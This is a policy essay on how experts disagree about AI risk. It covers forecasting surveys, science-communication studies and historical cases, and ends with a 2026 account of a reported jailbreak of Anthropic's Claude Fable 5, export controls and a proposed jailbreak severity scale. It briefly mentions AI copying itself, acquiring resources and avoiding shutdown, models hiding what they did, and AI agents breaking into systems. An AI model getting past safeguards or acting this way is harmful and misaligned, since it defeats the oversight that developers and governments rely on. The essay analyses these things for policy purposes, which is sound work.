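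The organisers asked participants to look for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. Suppose a sceptic puts the danger at 1% and thinks a certain warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing. If it appears, she will raise her estimate to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 0.41%. Weighted by their chances, these two figures must average to her present estimate (0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41 ≈ 1). A big change in one direction is therefore possible only if it is unlikely or the opposite change is also big.

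One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A typical pair of one sceptic and one worried participant differed by 22.7 percentage points, and they expected the answer to narrow that gap to about 21.5.

Both sides thought there was roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. They disagreed about how long AI would take to get far beyond human abilities, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. The two sides were closer on the chance of a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand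 years, which the sceptics put at a median of 30% and the worried participants at 40%.

These disagreements came from different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants were thinking of the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The worried participants were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, while the sceptics wanted evidence of AI doing something dangerous. Many security experts would agree with the sceptics about needing such evidence, though few of these sceptics were technical specialists of any kind.

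The organisers picked these 22 people because they disagreed strongly, so the gap between their forecasts is weak evidence about experts in general. The project also ended three years before AI agents began breaking into other companies' systems, and those break-ins may have changed some sceptics' minds. People with different forecasts can still agree on policy, which is close to an incompletely theorized agreement. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

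### What the larger panels found

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel whose launch needed a correction. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Because the experts say how uncertain they are as well as giving a best guess, the institute can divide the spread of their forecasts into two parts:

total variance = variance between experts' central estimates + average variance within each expert's own forecast

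In the early results, roughly half of the total spread came from disagreement between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty. If the experts had all come to agree without becoming any surer of their view, about half the spread would have remained.

The Forecasting Research Institute found no systematic differences of opinion between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy professionals. This suggests that people in the same profession may disagree as much as people in different ones, so choosing members from different professions may not balance a panel. However, these categories don't separate safety researchers from security experts, and the safety researchers in Field's study differed from the academics and engineers.

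The panel should eventually show whether experts' forecasts converge as evidence arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes how, in 2026, the institute repeated an earlier question about AI's effect on society by 2040. In the next survey, the same panel forecast both AI catastrophe and losses from cybercrime, the main worries of two of the three groups.

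A large panel can also give estimates that are hard to believe when combined. In the MIT survey, experts gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance each of ending in catastrophe. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The risks overlap, so the experts needn't believe the chance is that high. But they gave every risk a high probability, with all 24 coming out above 5% (Noetel 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). People who consider one risk at a time may pick 5% or 10% because it feels small, and a Delphi survey wouldn't correct that if most of the panel did it.

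Past accuracy so far hasn't helped much in deciding whom to believe. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast risks from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions had answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and that both underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, the superforecasters by more. These results don't show whose forecasts for 2100 are right.

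Conditional forecasts may be more useful to officials than forecasts of timing. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problems. Most of the experts didn't expect that to happen before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by the time the study came out. Officials could still use the 1.5% estimate even though most of the experts were wrong about the timing.

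### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Experts who agree on every probability can still disagree about how to spend the money. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, 20 of the 105 research areas were about fairness, accountability, ethics or privacy, but none of the 20 received enough ratings for its results to count. People who study those subjects would have been unlikely to skip them, so the ranking reflects the interests of those who answered.

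The best-known dispute over priorities is whether work on extreme risks distracts from the harm AI already does. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, summarise the case made by critics of AI safety. These critics argue that extreme risks are unlikely or speculative, but attract researchers, money and attention that could have gone to people AI already harms, many of them from marginalised groups. Those people then have to wait while others deal with a hypothetical danger. Engineers, in turn, complain that ethicists' calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague to build into a system.

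In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the part of the argument about attention. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity, as a source of immediate harm or as beneficial, and then said how much various risks worried them. The headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about harms such as bias and misinformation. People in all the experimental groups worried more about immediate harms than about extinction.

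The experiments are good evidence that members of the public can worry about both extinction and bias. They are weaker evidence about how a research funder or a parliamentary committee behaves. Someone who reads a headline about extinction can still worry about bias, but money a funder spends on one isn't available for the other. Reading a few headlines is also different from seeing years of coverage. Britain's AI Security Institute did drop bias from its work, but ministers justified this by citing criminals and national security, not extinction. The experiments weren't designed to show whether worry about extreme risks has taken money from other work, which is a question about budgets.

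People who rank the risks differently can still agree about who should act. The experts in the MIT survey gave the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, according to Noetel.

### How often safety and ethics researchers work together

If experts disagree partly because they rarely meet, more contact might help. Roytburg and Miller measured contact between AI safety and AI ethics researchers, not between safety and security researchers. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on either safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 9.5% of the selected papers contained keywords from both fields. They then mapped which researchers had written papers together. They didn't count citations, so their results don't measure how much the two fields read each other's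 work.

Roytburg and Miller's main figure is that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field, safety or ethics. It would have been about half if researchers had ignored field when choosing co-authors. But 51% of the people in the network had written on both subjects, and the figure seems to treat everyone as belonging to one field. The paper also reports that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations were within their own field. For each collaboration between the fields, that means 2.77 within safety and 2.14 within ethics, and 4.91 out of 5.91 is 83.1%. This calculation works only if Roytburg and Miller left out the people who wrote on both subjects or assigned each of them to one field, and either choice hides many of the people who connect the fields.

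They also counted how many steps separate two researchers, where one step joins people who have written a paper together. Within five steps, a safety researcher could reach 16.9% of ethics researchers, compared with 21.5% if field labels were assigned randomly, so there is a real gap between the fields. But ethics is itself a loosely connected field. An ethics researcher could reach only 15.0% of other ethics researchers in five steps, so ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

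Roytburg and Miller warn that the links between the fields are fragile, because 88.1% of the shortest routes between them go through the best-connected 5% of authors. This warning is weaker than it sounds, since the figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the labels at random. That suggests a few prolific authors connect the whole network.

The study doesn't measure the divide between safety and security. Roytburg and Miller told the language model to reject papers on traditional cybersecurity, yet their safety keywords included "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection", both kinds of attack. They also kept 112 of the 130 papers from a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. So they counted some AI security research as safety and excluded the security experts who work on ordinary software. Researchers could use the same method to measure this divide by adding the main computer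 security conferences and labelling security separately.

### What more contact could settle

Disagreements about words should be the easiest to settle. An official can ask experts for the chance that a cyber-attack will cost more than $100 billion by 2031, instead of the chance of a "catastrophe". Experts who meet can also ask each other what they mean.

Discussion between the groups helps with factual disagreements when one group has evidence that another lacks, such as records of a model hiding what it was doing. If no group has the evidence, an experiment would help more than discussion. The people who rated datacentre security already knew the subject and still disagreed.

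Forecasts of distant events seem to respond least to discussion. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars who did research with people who held opposing theories. Asked whether the work had changed anyone's beliefs, about 34% said it had, 24% said it hadn't and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when each theory holds. These results are more encouraging than those from the eight weeks of argument about extinction, but the scholars could collect data together to test their theories, and forecasts of human extinction can't be tested that way. Experts who disagree about 2100 can at least write down in advance which test results would change their minds, and by how much.

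When the groups disagree about priorities, contact between them can clear up suspicion. An ethics researcher might learn, for example, that a safety researcher also cares about biased algorithms. But an official still has to choose which of their proposals an agency should fund, and should be able to explain that choice to the side that loses.

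## Whether visible disagreement weakens expert advice

The case for a joint position rests on the premise that experts lose influence when officials can see them disagree. Many experiments have tested how people respond to agreement and disagreement among scientists, mostly about climate change, vaccines and genetically modified food, but nearly all the participants were members of the public. The experiments on officials mostly tested how they respond to evidence or to experts who agree, so they only partly address the premise.

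### Telling the public that experts agree

In a typical experiment, some participants read that 97% of climate scientists agree that people are changing the climate, and others don't. Everyone then estimates how many scientists agree and says what they believe themselves. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2022) combined 43 experiments of this kind, 33 of them about climate change. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) tested the 97% message on 10,527 volunteers, who initially underestimated the consensus by an average of 12 percentage points.

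The table gives the effects in standard deviations so that results from different questionnaires can be compared. An effect of 0.55 means that the average person who read the message gave a higher answer than about 71% of the people who didn't. For an effect of 0.12 the figure is about 55%, and for no effect it is 50%.

| Question | 43 pooled experiments | 27 countries |
|---|---|---|
| How many scientists agree? | 0.55 | 0.47 |
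| Is the scientific claim true? | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| How worried are you? | – | 0.05 |
| Do you support public action? | – | 0.02 |

Changing what people think scientists believe is much easier than changing what they want the government to do. The effect of 0.02 for public action is too small to distinguish from zero.

Some of the participants in the 27 countries also read that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis. This did not further change their worry or their support for action. Većkalov and colleagues suggest that people had already guessed a figure close to 88%, or that 88% wasn't high enough to impress them. The second explanation would be discouraging for anyone hoping to use a consensus message about AI. Van Stekelenburg and colleagues counted a percentage as a consensus only if it was at least 82%. In Field's survey, 77% of experts agreed that AI researchers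 should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which is below that threshold even though the statement was mild.

*A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025), in contrast, found a significant indirect increase in support for public action. It pooled nine studies with 12,975 participants to test whether a message corrects people's idea of the consensus, whether this changes their beliefs and worries, and whether those in turn raise support. The finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the result from the 27 countries, because effects shrink as they pass along a chain. Suppose a message raises perceived consensus by 0.5 standard deviations, each unit of perceived consensus raises belief by 0.2, and each unit of belief raises support by 0.3. Support then rises by 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.03, which a direct comparison could easily miss.

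The later links in such a chain are also harder to prove, because researchers can randomly assign who reads a message but not who becomes worried. In *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, a study of vaccination, messages raised people's estimates of the medical consensus by about 10 percentage points. People with higher estimates tended to support vaccination more, but the experiments produced no evidence that raising the estimates increased support.

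### Telling the public that experts disagree

*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. It sorts messages by the kind of uncertainty they express: a gap in knowledge, a numerical range or probability, a disagreement among experts, or a reminder that any scientific finding may change. According to the review, most of the harm to people's beliefs and to the message's credibility came from disagreement, which never had a positive effect overall. Ranges and probabilities had either a positive effect or none.

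The result for disagreement is a little weaker than it sounds. In at least five of the 17 articles that found harm, the only overall harm listed is that participants thought the experts were less certain, which anyone who understood the message should have thought. Gustafson and Rice also seem to have overlooked an exception in their table, an experiment on electromagnetic fields in which reading about a disagreement improved people's opinion of the state of scientific knowledge.

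A newer analysis, *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025), found that disagreement made attitudes modestly less favourable, by 0.12 standard deviations, and had no clear effect on credibility. It also found that numerical ranges made attitudes less favourable by 0.15 standard deviations. This contradicts the earlier review, but the figure comes from only three studies.

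It therefore isn't settled whether experts should present a disagreement as a range. After eight weeks of arguing about extinction, the sceptics' median estimate of its probability was 0.12% and the worried participants' was 20%. An adviser could report this as a quarrel between two camps or as a range of estimates. The older review favours the range, but one this wide may still sound like a quarrel.

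A single opposing text can greatly weaken a consensus message. In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, when participants read about the scientific consensus and also saw a real petition claiming that there was none, the message lost most of its effect. Warning people about the petition preserved up to two-thirds of the effect. AI experts would find this remedy harder to use, because the climate petition was misleading, while the organisers of a petition against a joint statement on AI may be right that the field hasn't reached a consensus.

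Expert agreement can also reduce support for a policy among people who distrust scientists. Gustafson and Rice describe an experiment by Aklin and Urpelainen, who told participants that 60%, 80% or 98% of experts supported an environmental policy. More agreement increased support among people who trusted scientists and reduced it among those who didn't, possibly because near-unanimity made them suspect collusion. In the 27 countries, people with low trust corrected their estimates of the consensus at least as much as others did. Both results could hold if distrustful people accept that the experts agree but hold it against them. Senator Cruz reacted similarly when the heads of AI companies appeared to agree.

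### How officials respond to expert opinion

Two studies suggest that officials might be harder to persuade than the public, so results from the public may not carry over to them. *Ideological polarization on anthropogenic climate change is stronger among politicians*, which covers eight countries, reports that right-leaning politicians were less likely than right-leaning citizens to believe that people are changing the climate. *Motivated reasoning and policy information* reports that local politicians in Denmark resisted attempts to reduce their bias more than citizens did.

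Yet the most relevant experiment on officials found that experts persuaded them. Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, surveyed local and state policymakers in the United States about needle exchanges, the safety of genetically modified food, and rent control. Everyone read a short summary of each debate, and a randomly chosen group also read what experts thought. Gaines, in *Does Expert Opinion Matter to Politicians?*, explains that those who read the experts' views were more likely to take a similar position, even when it went against the usual view in their party. Lee later showed the experts' views to officials who hadn't seen them. Those who had agreed least with the experts changed their views the most, though they also had the most room to change.

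These officials changed their positions on policy, whereas the climate messages barely changed the public's. The content of the messages may explain some of the difference. The officials learned what experts thought of rent control itself, but someone who learns that 97% of scientists think humans are causing climate change doesn't learn what those scientists think of a carbon tax. If so, a joint position that recommends a specific measure should influence officials more than one that only describes a danger.

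The experts in these debates mostly agreed, and the experiment compared officials who heard their view with officials who didn't. It is good evidence that officials listen to experts, but it can't show how much less they would have listened if the experts had been divided.

The nearest evidence on conflicting advice comes from an experiment by Vivalt, Coville and KC, in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*. They asked policymakers to choose between programmes that differed in their estimated effect on enrolment rates and in whether a local expert recommended them. The policymakers would accept an effect 5 percentage points smaller for a programme the expert recommended. A single trusted expert can therefore compete with formal evidence. Supporters of a joint position should worry that a minister may give more weight to a favourite adviser than to a large number of signatories.

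### Whether officials notice uncertainty

Disagreement weakens advice only if officials notice it and give the advice less weight. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested how well officials make a similar adjustment for uncertain research. They surveyed government officials, development staff and researchers at workshops run by two development banks, in cities including Lagos and Washington. Participants estimated how likely various effects of a programme were, saw new results with either a narrow or a wide margin of error, and then estimated again.

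In statistical theory, a person who sees a new study should revise an estimate like this:

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (study's result − old estimate), where *k* = *v*² / (*v*² + *s*²)

Here *v*² is the variance of the person's own belief and *s*² is the variance of the study's result. Suppose an official expects a safety rule to prevent 10 incidents a year, with a variance of 16, and a study estimates 20. If the study is precise, with a variance of 4, *k* is 0.8 and the official should move to 18. If it is imprecise, with a variance of 64, *k* is 0.2 and the official should move only to 12. Someone who gives too little weight to precision might end up at 16 in the first case and 14 in the second.

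Vivalt and Coville found this kind of neglect, and also found that participants changed their views more in response to good news than bad. Participants became overconfident, with ranges of likely values 31% narrower than the theory allows. Researchers were no better at this than officials. Participants paid more attention to precision when they saw a study's sample size instead of its margin of error.

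When experts disagree, their average estimate is less certain, like the result of a study with a wide margin of error. If officials neglect disagreement the way they neglect wide margins of error, a divided panel would influence them almost as much as a united one, and the main danger would be that they are too confident in its average. This is a guess, because the experiment varied the precision of individual results and not the disagreement between them. It also assumes that officials see an average, but they often meet in person with two experts who contradict each other.

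Experiments on whether policymakers discount weak evidence have had mixed results. *Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence?* describes tests on 3,500 mayors and councillors in six Western democracies. Most treated unreliable evidence as informative, and when the reported effect was large, weak evidence persuaded them as well as strong evidence did. In Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, Daniel Bergan and colleagues describe a more encouraging result from 232 elected local officials in the United States. Strong evidence raised support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale, and weak evidence had almost no effect. However, some of the weak evidence was very weak, such as a local news story about one small programme.

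Policymakers seem to give research more weight when they also read a short explanation of how it was done. Nakajima (2021), in *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers*, asked American education officials to predict the effect of expanding charter schools and then showed them other people's estimates. The officials changed their predictions more in response to researchers' estimates than to those of fellow officials. Six weeks later, they still gave the research nearly 20% of the weight and their own earlier view the rest. The effect was large and lasting only among officials who had also read a brief, plain account of how the researchers had reached their estimate. AI experts who disagree with each other might help officials by giving them the same kind of account.

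These studies measured questionnaire answers, which don't commit anyone to act. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2019) also measured what local governments did, working with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors and other officials were willing to pay for research findings and changed their beliefs after seeing them. When mayors learned that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes, their towns became about 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. The letters are cheap and have few opponents, unlike most of what AI experts disagree about.

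*The Role of Scientific Expertise in COVID-19 Policy-making*, which compares Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Britain, describes how politicians relied most heavily on medical experts at the start of the pandemic, when it was least clear what would work. Later the experts still urged caution, but politicians wanted to lift restrictions for economic and social reasons. On this account, the experts lost influence because their advice conflicted with those economic and social aims, and agreement among the experts wouldn't have removed that conflict.

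### Experiments on AI

Recent studies of opinion about AI are related to whether visible disagreement weakens expert advice, but they don't test it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard University event. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. Among the few who called themselves experts, everyone who changed their mind became less worried. Attendees were hardly typical, since 96% agreed afterwards that AI risk should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a national poll. The survey also had no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the arguments. Field's randomised experiment, which used short written passages, found hardly any change.

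There is even less evidence about officials and AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) mentions only one earlier study of what American policymakers think about AI, a survey of 690 local officials. A direct test would be fairly easy to design. In November 2025, The People Lab's *What policymakers want* (2026) surveyed 1,713 local policymakers in the United States, who weighed descriptions of evidence that varied in several ways at once. Researchers could use the same format to describe a reporting law for AI incidents and vary which of the three expert groups support it. They could measure whether, for example, losing the security experts' backing reduces support for the law more than losing the technologists' backing.

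### The test-ban debate of 1963

In August 1963, American senators heard conflicting expert testimony on the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The physicist Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, argued that the ban would stop the United States from learning what it needed to know for missile defense. Herbert York, another physicist, supported the treaty. Both men had directed the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, so senators couldn't choose between them by comparing their credentials.

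A reader commenting on an essay by the AI policy writer Anton Leicht quotes a history of the debate over an arms control ban. According to that history, the scientists' reliance on their expertise "proved a weakness" because equally qualified colleagues questioned whether the ban was feasible or worthwhile. The ban then lost force as an arms control measure, and the public became less inclined to see scientists as objective.

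The outcome only partly supports this. The Senate approved the treaty that September by 80 votes to 19, so the scientists' division didn't defeat it. The treaty still allowed underground tests, but negotiators had settled that in Moscow before the hearings began. Opponents did win safeguards, including a vigorous programme of underground testing. The heads of the armed forces made their support conditional on these safeguards, and President Kennedy promised to provide them. Teller's warnings probably made these demands easier to defend, but the generals had their own reasons for making them.

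Senators could cite Teller to justify voting against the treaty or York to justify voting for it. A researcher writing for the Scholars Strategy Network, an association of American academics, argues that policymakers often claim scientists are divided even when the disagreement is minimal, and recommends standard methods for measuring what scientists think. Using these methods on AI would help counter false claims that experts are divided, but would also reveal when they agree less than claimed.

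### When a united front turns out to be wrong

The test-ban negotiations also include a case where experts agreed too early. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva and concluded that a network of about 170 control posts could detect most underground explosions down to five kilotons. American tests that autumn suggested the network would perform much worse. When the United States presented the new data in January 1959, the Soviet side refused to reopen the agreed conclusions and suspected a trick. The scientists had been honest, but their joint report made the mistake harder to correct.

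In 1989 a group of British scientists under the zoologist Richard Southwood judged that BSE, a fatal brain disease in cattle, was most unlikely to affect people, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if they were wrong. Ministers and officials kept repeating the reassurance and usually left out the warning. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE was the likely cause of a new fatal disease in people. A public inquiry concluded in 2000 that the public felt betrayed and had lost confidence in what the government told them about risk.

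A joint statement can also mislead people about where it came from. In February 2020, 27 scientists signed a letter in *The Lancet* that condemned suggestions that COVID-19 did not have a natural origin. Emails released later showed that one signatory, Peter Daszak, had organised the letter and didn't want it to look like the work of any one organisation. The letter didn't disclose that his own organisation had worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The journal published a fuller statement of his interests in June 2021. Critics have used the letter against scientists ever since, but its effect on trust can't be separated from the effects of everything else that happened during the pandemic.

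Experimental evidence also supports this. Eleonore Batteux and colleagues (2022) showed British adults a government announcement about how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked, phrased either with certainty or with some doubt, and then gave them conflicting information. People who had read the confident version lost more trust in the government. The participants were members of the public, and the announcement came from one government representative, not from experts who had hidden a disagreement. Officials would probably react similarly if experts presented a joint position and their disagreement later became public, but this experiment can't confirm that.

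Experts can seek influence while showing that they disagree. *There Is No One Truth*, a study of German advisory committees during the pandemic, describes a committee in the state of Thuringia that set out scientific disagreements openly, much as Beatty and Moore recommend. In some circumstances, policymakers had to justify departing from its advice. A government could similarly require officials to respond to advice from a panel on AI, even when the panel's members were divided.

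## Two urgent cases in 2026: the Fable 5 export order and the lattice cryptography results

Officials can rarely commission a panel when a technical warning arrives. In June 2026 the US government had to judge the severity of a flaw in an AI model's safeguards. It acted within about a day, when almost nobody outside the government and the companies had seen the evidence. In November it had to judge whether AI had broken the encryption meant to protect data from future quantum computers. That time, a panel of cryptographers published a joint answer the day the results came out.

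### From Amazon's report to the export order

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyber-attacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that use its models to secure software. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

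On Thursday evening Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a jailbreak (a way to get past a model's safeguards). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter imposing export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using either model even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone, and Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m.

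Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had money to lose by reporting the flaw. That makes its warning more credible than one from a pure rival, although Amazon also develops competing models. Amazon declined to discuss what it had told the government.

### How serious the jailbreak was

Accounts of the report conflicted. Axios' sources said the researchers had reached parts of the Mythos model that threatened national security. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the technique "only involved routine defensive cybersecurity work".

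The design of the safeguards explains part of the gap. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look dangerous. It set Fable 5's classifiers to also block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. Someone can therefore get past the classifiers without obtaining anything harmful. Anthropic classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June as a minor one that reached only this margin, rather than a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one harmful behaviour, or a universal one, which unlocks a whole class of them.

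Anthropic supported its view with tests. In Amazon's report, Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws. All eight other models it tried could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. This is good evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have led Fable 5 to produce. Anthropic also had a strong interest in the answer.

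The government defended the order partly by criticising Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. The government had a stronger argument in Amazon's report, which, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, convinced officials that people would soon find jailbreaks that reached the model's dangerous abilities. On this view, it hardly matters that weaker models could do the same things, because the report was a sign that the safeguards would fail. Anthropic itself had warned of serious damage if people misused the model's cyber abilities.

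That was a forecast, and nobody could have checked it on a Friday afternoon. The order also went further than the forecast required. It covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given fewer safeguards and released only to trusted partners, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards was a poor reason to restrict Mythos 5. It shut out US allies and foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff.

The Commerce Department has its own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, they later tested both the original safeguards and an improved version, and agreed that these were "extraordinarily strong". If they thought this of the original version, the department could have learned something useful by asking them before it acted.

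### What Katie Moussouris read

Anthropic privately gave the report to Katie Moussouris, the disclosure specialist who later wrote about the PHP embargo, and asked for her opinion. She was well placed to judge it because she had held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026) and was on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which issued the order. She said in an Atlantic article that Anthropic wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Anthropic had chosen her, and nobody else outside the companies and the government seems to have read the report at that point.

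In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris argued that the researchers had mostly shown the model doing what defenders need. They had tested it on open-source code with known flaws and on new code with planted flaws. She thought that no developer could remove the behaviour without making the model worse at defence, and that foreign models not subject to American export controls would match Fable 5 within months.

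Moussouris had seen a similar mistake before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting countries on weapons and sensitive technology, added controls on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it also covered people who report flaws and respond to attacks. She served on the American expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions for them.

Her reading is the best outside evidence on the report, but she judged only whether the behaviour in the report was dangerous. Officials were also worried about what a more determined attacker would find next, a question on which her expertise in disclosure gave her less of an advantage.

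### The security leaders' letter

Two days after the order, 54 security practitioners, company security chiefs and vendors signed an open letter to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. By 15 June the letter had about 100 signatories (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*), including Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook and Yahoo, Chris Wysopal of Veracode and Moussouris. They asked the government to lift the controls and commit to an "open, scientific and transparent process" for judging AI risks (Poireault, 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*).

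The signatories argued that other models could find the same flaws and that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". Luta Security acknowledges in its post that Moussouris's colleagues hadn't read the report when they signed. They relied on Anthropic's public statement and on her for their knowledge of what Amazon had found. If their errors on that question had a correlation of, say, 0.9, 100 signatories would provide about as much evidence as 1.1 independent experts.

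The signatories knew much more about the model's value to defenders than about the jailbreak. People who run security teams can tell from experience, without Amazon's report, whether a tool that finds ordinary bugs helps them. The letter was therefore strong evidence that defenders would miss the model, but weak evidence that the jailbreak was harmless. Some signatories worked for companies that sell security products. Those named in press reports all worked in security, so the letter was a joint position from one of the three expert groups.

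The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote that his department had spent two weeks working with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", which suggests that most of the analysis followed the order. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the department under George W. Bush, welcomed the decision but wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop.

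It is hard to tell how much the letter contributed. The signatories had wanted the controls lifted because they considered the risk ordinary, but the government lifted them after Anthropic trained a new classifier. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Moussouris had said the behaviour couldn't "meaningfully be fixed", which was wrong if blocking it counts as a fix, but had correctly predicted that a fix would have drawbacks for defenders, and later complained about "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

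### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to rate jailbreaks. On 30 June it announced it was drafting a rating system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* pointed out that the system was based on CVSS, the scale security experts use for software flaws.

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores four factors and adds them up.

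| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can already do this with other tools | Speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | Works on a single flaw | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many attempts | Works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work and stays confidential | Already public |

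If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum rating. Assessors can raise the rating, for instance if nobody can fix the problem soon, but they can't lower it.

Going by Anthropic's own comparison with eight other models, the jailbreak in Amazon's report would probably have rated CJS-0. An official who had that rating on 12 June would at least have known to ask whether the comparison was right. An outside tester could have started checking it the same day, because other developers' models were available.

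The scale also measures harm against the tools attackers already have, which settles in advance a point that the government and Anthropic disagreed about. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak today would rate zero because every scanner detects the flaw. This approach makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but it also means that ratings fall whenever competing models become more dangerous, even though nobody is any safer. A safety researcher might also treat a jailbreak as a warning that the developer can't reliably control its model, and none of the four criteria measures that.

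A scale also doesn't settle who does the rating. Gleave co-wrote *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* from experience as the head of FAR.AI, a safety non-profit that tests models for many leading developers before release. The paper complains that developers listen to reports but dispute how severe the findings are, set their own timetables for fixing them and don't guarantee to act. A common scale would help with disputes over severity only if someone other than the developer could apply it.

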